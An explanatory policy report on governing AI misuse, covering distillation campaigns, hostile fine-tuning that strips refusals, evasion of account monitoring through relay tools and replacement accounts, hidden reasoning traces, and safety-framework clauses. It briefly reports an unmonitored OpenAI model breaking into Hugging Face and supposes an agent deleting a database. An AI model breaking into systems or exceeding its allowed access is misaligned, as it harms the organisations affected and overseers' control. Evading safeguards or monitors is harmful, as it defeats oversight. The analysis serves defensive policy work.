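The developer of an open-weight model has one chance to find a problem before copies spread. Under OpenAI's framework, publishing weights can require a new assessment, and testers are supposed to fine-tune the model as an attacker would. Enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, as Casper and colleagues point out, so a useful test measures how much data, money and skill the attack takes.

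Developers could also test for the elicitation attack by fine-tuning the model on a leading closed model's harmless answers and measuring its dangerous abilities again. OpenAI's framework is less demanding for models that OpenAI derives from others. If the original was below the "High" risk level, a distilled or fine-tuned version ordinarily needs no additional safety measures unless there is reason to believe its abilities have risen significantly. Training on a much stronger model's answers ought to count as such a reason. But no test before release can measure the effect of fine-tuning on answers from a model that doesn't exist yet.

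Releasing a model in stages gives the developer time to watch for unexpected uses and change its plans. Z.AI held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks, which is long enough to notice an obvious problem but probably not one that develops slowly. Hostile fine-tuning is expensive to do well, so a rule requiring it of everyone would burden universities and small companies most. A rule could exempt models well below the frontier, but this exemption would miss a small model with one unusual skill.

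### Checking who the users are

Identity checks make it harder for a banned user to return, and they let a developer offer sensitive help to people it has reason to trust. They work less well when someone buys access through another person's account, because the check identifies only the original account holder. ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in 'Industrial-Scale Campaign'* describes a House Foreign Affairs Committee investigation that found vendors openly selling access to American models on the Chinese shopping site Taobao. The top listings for Claude showed 50,000 transactions, at a fraction of Anthropic's price.

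Anthropic responded to distillation by tightening verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes that fraudulent accounts most often exploited. Much of the burden therefore falls on students, researchers and small companies, who are among the people that special access is meant to help.

Developers could use the same approach against elicitation attacks. Llama learned most from answers in the field closest to the test tasks, so a developer could reserve detailed answers in that field for verified chemists. But suppose 100,000 people a month ask about it and ten of them intend harm. A check that stops eight of the ten might also deter 5% of everyone else, or about 5,000 honest people. A chemist at a large company may need only a few minutes to pass the check, but a self-taught student, or a researcher in a country the developer doesn't serve,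 may have no way to qualify.

That could still be worthwhile if the eight would otherwise cause a catastrophe. It is harder to justify if they can get similar answers from a less guarded model, as Z.AI did when Fable's safeguards got in its way. If only one company restricts harmless science, it alone loses customers, and the restriction may provide little protection. The measure makes more sense if every developer of a sufficiently capable closed model adopts it.

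### Monitoring across requests and accounts

Investigators also have to compare accounts, because monitoring them one at a time would have revealed little about the July campaign against OpenAI. Anthropic identified DeepSeek from identical patterns of use, shared payment methods and coordinated timing across accounts.

Operators can adapt to this. The House committee found that Chinese users reached American models through open-source "relay" tools, which intercept requests and send them by another route. People had copied and modified two of the public code repositories about 11,000 times. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* adds that new accounts replaced the ones Anthropic banned within hours. A small elicitation attack from a single account would be even harder to find.

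A monitor sensitive enough to find rare attackers will also flag many innocent people. Suppose a company has 10 million accounts and attackers use 1,000 of them. A monitor that detects 90% of the attackers' accounts and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest would flag 900 attackers' accounts and about 10,000 honest customers' accounts. The company would need staff to review these cases before banning anyone, which would require reading private conversations.

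*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's newest monitoring system requires roughly 20% more computing power. The system examines the model's internal activity at every token and aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. Since 7 August 2026, OpenAI has applied it whenever Astra, then an unreleased model, uses tools. The company had not been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face, because it had underestimated what that model could do.

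### Sharing warning signs

Each company sees only the requests it receives, so it needs help to track an operator who moves to a competitor. Anthropic says it shares technical indicators of distillation with other laboratories, cloud providers and the authorities. A payment method or network address that one company links to an attack can help another find the same operator.

Companies can also warn each other about flaws in their own systems, as OpenAI did about the weakness that exposed its hidden reasoning. Johnson reports that outside researchers told OpenAI about a similar vulnerability in August, after the company had stopped the campaign but well before it published its account on 30 September. During those two months, other developers had to rely on private warnings or find the flaw themselves.

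Shared indicators could help with open-weight models that attackers rent, if the hosting companies took part, but not with models that attackers run on their own computers. Ament and colleagues built working attacks on Firefox without triggering a safeguard at any provider, so many hosts would first have to start monitoring for misuse.

A customer wrongly flagged by one laboratory could lose access to all of them, perhaps without learning why. The laboratories also compete with some of the companies they report. OpenAI may have good reasons for withholding its evidence against Moonshot, but without that evidence outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI is warning about an attacker or complaining about a rival. An appeals process and an independent body with access to the records would reduce both problems.

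### Hiding or spoiling the reasoning

Hiding a model's reasoning keeps it from distillers and, as OpenAI notes, protects information that the model withheld from its final answer. O'Shei objects that customers can then no longer follow how the model reached its result. If an automated agent misreads an instruction and decides to clear a database, its reasoning may reveal this before it deletes anything. O'Shei concedes that such reasoning is not always reliable, but without it a bad process can run longer before anyone notices. A summary of the reasoning might leave out the warning, and the customer can't check whether it has.

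Developers could show full traces to verified business customers, but a distiller could try to become a customer or buy traces from one. Developers could also let an independent monitor read the traces and alert the customer to problems. That would preserve some of the safety benefit, though the customer would have to trust the monitor's judgement of what counts as a problem.

Another approach leaves the trace visible but makes it worse training material. *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) describes altering the probabilities from which a teacher model picks each token, so that its reasoning would harm a student model trained on it. The researchers tested the method on two sets of mathematics problems. In a talk on the paper, one of them gave an example in which the teacher still solved 80% of the problems. Students trained on its altered traces reached about 45% accuracy, compared with 62%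 for students trained on ordinary traces from an equally accurate teacher.

The altered traces were mostly reasonable, but some traces for school problems about money contained fragments of computer code. Honest customers who read the traces to check the work would have to put up with these. The speaker also expected distillers could get around the method by filtering the text. Javaheri and colleagues' experiments suggest that a student model can recover from such defences with further reinforcement learning.

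### Hardening the targets

Fixing a browser flaw protects users from every model that could have exploited it, whether open or closed, alone or in a chain. OpenAI's framework lists the safeguards it expects for each dangerous ability, and nearly all of them control OpenAI's own models. The only ones that would also help against another developer's model are commitments to contribute to better cyberdefence and, for the most dangerous biological abilities, to pandemic preparedness.

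Project Glasswing began with about 40 organisations, and Anthropic later extended it to about 150 more in over fifteen countries. OpenAI has planned free scanning for selected non-commercial open-source projects, which could reach some of the volunteers Glasswing left out. Attackers can still target projects that no programme has selected.

Finding more flaws also creates work for the people who have to fix them. A volunteer maintainer who receives fifty reports from a scanner must decide which are real and write repairs that don't break the software for its users. Money and staff for maintainers may therefore do as much good as another scanner. Installing the repairs is slower and less interesting than finding flaws, and hospitals and water companies need help with it.

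Hardening is most difficult in biology, because the human body can't be updated quickly the way software can. Vaccines, disease surveillance and checks on orders of dangerous materials would help whichever model an attacker used, but they take years to build.

### Company rules about rivals' releases

OpenAI's framework lets the company relax its safeguards if another developer releases a model with dangerous abilities and no comparable protection. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened, and it must judge that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, stay more protective than the other developer, and share information to support its claim that it is more protective. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group also considers the risk from other developers' models when it decides whether the company's safeguards are sufficient.

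The capability thresholds are more stable. In biology, OpenAI asks how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021, so a rival's release in 2026 can't make an OpenAI model look less capable. It can only change the safeguards OpenAI requires.

The case for such a clause is that refusing honest customers achieves little if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. Anthropic applies similar reasoning to Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. A company that never removed a safeguard would eventually block tasks that people could do with an open-weight model on a laptop.

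Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when OpenAI published it. One weakness is that OpenAI could easily stay "more protective than the other AI developer" if that developer has published weights from which anyone can remove the refusals. If OpenAI lowered its safeguards on that basis, a second company could lower its own to just above OpenAI's new level, and each company would see its own change as small.

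The clause also treats models as substitutes. Kimi K3 did well on short hacking exercises but struggled to keep a long operation going. If OpenAI had relaxed its safeguards across cybersecurity in response to such a model, OpenAI's own models could have supplied the ability to sustain a long operation that Kimi lacked. A careful assessment of overall risk should catch this, but only if the assessors consider what the two models could do together. It would be safer to relax safeguards for one task at a time, after checking that an open model can already do that task.

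OpenAI may soon have to decide whether to use the clause. *Path to Astra*, which OpenAI published in September 2026, rates Astra "Critical" in cybersecurity, the company's highest level, and still applies the April 2025 framework. AISI expects open-weight models to match today's closed frontier during 2027. But Constantin reports that OpenAI is rewriting the framework, so OpenAI may change or drop the clause.

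The second version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from October 2024, contained a similar provision. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, but it would then acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy to separate what it would do alone from what it recommended for the whole industry. The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework states more broadly that some protections do society little good if only one company adopts them, and that Google DeepMind's own adoption may depend on whether others do the same.

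### European rules on modified models

Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model must document it. If the model poses "systemic risk", the provider must also assess and reduce that risk. The law presumes such a risk when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetical operations, and the European Commission can also designate models trained with less computation. Open-source models are exempt from some of the documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk.

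Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, someone who modifies a model usually becomes a provider in their own right if the modification took more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Their duties as a provider then cover the modification.

That threshold spares thousands of small businesses from paperwork, but it misses most of the dangerous modifications researchers have described. The computing power needed for training rises roughly in line with the amount of text, so if a developer trained a model on 15 trillion tokens, somebody fine-tuning the whole model would need about 5 trillion to reach a third of the original computing power. O'Brien and colleagues used 305 million tokens to attack their filtered models, the elicitation attack took several thousand answers, and removing a model's refusals can take far less.

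The rules also fit distillation poorly. A laboratory that trains its own model on Claude's answers is the provider of a new model, and its duties don't depend on which teacher model it used. But distillation can give a student model more ability for the same computing power, so a distilled model could be dangerous while staying below the computing threshold that triggers the presumption. The Commission would then have to notice and designate it.

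The EU's voluntary code of practice, also from July 2025, allows lighter testing of a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with one already assessed. This is sensible for a minor update. It is riskier for a specialised version that scores no higher overall but can do one step the original couldn't, because the comparison doesn't cover what an attacker could build with both models.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for the company's European legal duties, uses the law's computing thresholds. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does not, so the two may treat the same model differently. Neither approach is enough by itself. Computing thresholds are easy to verify but are a poor guide to danger, and capability thresholds, though a better guide, leave more to the company's judgement.

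### American action on distillation

In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, published a memo accusing foreign actors, chiefly in China, of "industrial-scale" distillation. He argued that distillation let them offer seemingly comparable products at a fraction of the cost and strip out security measures. He promised that the administration would share information about these campaigns with American AI companies, help them coordinate, work with them on best practices for detecting and stopping distillation, and explore ways to hold the foreign actors accountable.

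He accused Moonshot by name in July. The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026) reports China's answer that its AI industry had progressed independently. In September, the joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI gave companies a description of the distillers' methods to use in their own defences.

The legal basis for punishment is less settled. Toner (2026) told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the February campaigns violated the American companies' terms of service, which is a matter of contract. Just Security's article considers charges of trade secret theft or unauthorised computer access, but notes that a model's outputs may not count as trade secrets and that people in China would be hard to prosecute.

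The article therefore recommends sanctions in three stages. The Commerce Department would first add DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax to the Entity List, which restricts exports to named organisations. A new executive order would then let the government cut off their access to American cloud computing and penalise individuals and proxy services. If the companies still did not stop, the government would block them from the American financial system. At each stage, the companies could reduce the pressure by dismantling their networks of fraudulent accounts.

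There is already some evidence about the first stage. The department put Zhipu, now also known as Z.AI, on the Entity List in January 2025. By Anthropic's account, the company was still collecting Claude's answers in the summer of 2026, and it released GLM-5.3 that August. The listing may have slowed Z.AI by making chips harder to get, but it did not stop the distillation. The article warns that listed companies can set up new subsidiaries or use data centres abroad, and that China might retaliate by restricting exports of critical minerals.

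### Whether American developers should distil too

Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, and others argue that American open-weight developers should distil closed models too. If Chinese laboratories ignore the terms of service and American ones obey them, the terms mainly hold back the Americans, and people who want an open-weight model choose a Chinese one because it is better.

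Distillation is also common in the United States. In Interconnects, Lambert calls it an industry standard, though he says its use with closed models has always been a grey area. Nvidia's latest Nemotron models are in large part distilled from Chinese open-weight models, and the Olmo models Lambert worked on learned from both open and closed ones. Court proceedings revealed that Elon Musk's xAI had distilled OpenAI's models. Just Security's article also raises the charge that American laboratories are being hypocritical, since they trained their own models on text scraped from the internet.

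However, a laboratory that spends billions on a model has a reasonable claim to stop competitors from using the model's answers to build a substitute. If it can't earn that money back, it may hide more of its models' reasoning or offer its best models to fewer customers. Using fraudulent accounts is also wrong, even if distillation itself is acceptable.

The student model's country of origin matters much less for safety than what its developer does with it. An attacker can strip the refusals from an American open-weight model as easily as from a Chinese one. Permission to distil could help if the closed laboratory attached conditions, such as testing the student against hostile fine-tuning and releasing it in stages. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes authorised distillation, for instance to adapt a model to the life sciences, from adversarial distillation. An unconditional licence to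 distil and publish would speed the spread of abilities that closed models' safeguards restrict.

### Safety and competition

One way to separate the two motives is to imagine a distilled model that has excellent safeguards and never leaves its developer's servers. Stopping the distillation would protect sales of the teacher model but do little to prevent misuse by the public. A government might still want to stop it for national security reasons, because ordinary safeguards don't address the developer's own uses, such as military hacking or surveillance.

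| Measure | Effect on misuse | Effect on competition |
|---|---|---|
| Hardening targets | Reduces it whichever model attackers use | Little |
| Joint testing, and hostile fine-tuning before release | Can prevent or delay a dangerous release | Adds costs, especially for small developers |
| Monitoring and identity checks for harmful use | Reduce it on the guarded model | Little |
| Tiered access to harmless science | May reduce elicitation attacks if most developers join in | Costs a company customers if it acts alone |
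| Hiding reasoning | Protects withheld information and slows some distillation | Strongly protects the teacher's developer |
| Sanctions for distillation | Depend on whether the student would be published or misused | Strongly protect American laboratories |
| Relaxing safeguards after a rival's release | Can increase it | Lets the company keep its customers |

Measures that protect a company's sales can also improve safety, and hiding a model's reasoning may be one of them. Such measures will attract money and political support without much help because they benefit companies commercially. Securing a hospital's old computer system or testing two rivals' models together gives no company a market advantage, so governments are more likely to have to pay for that work.
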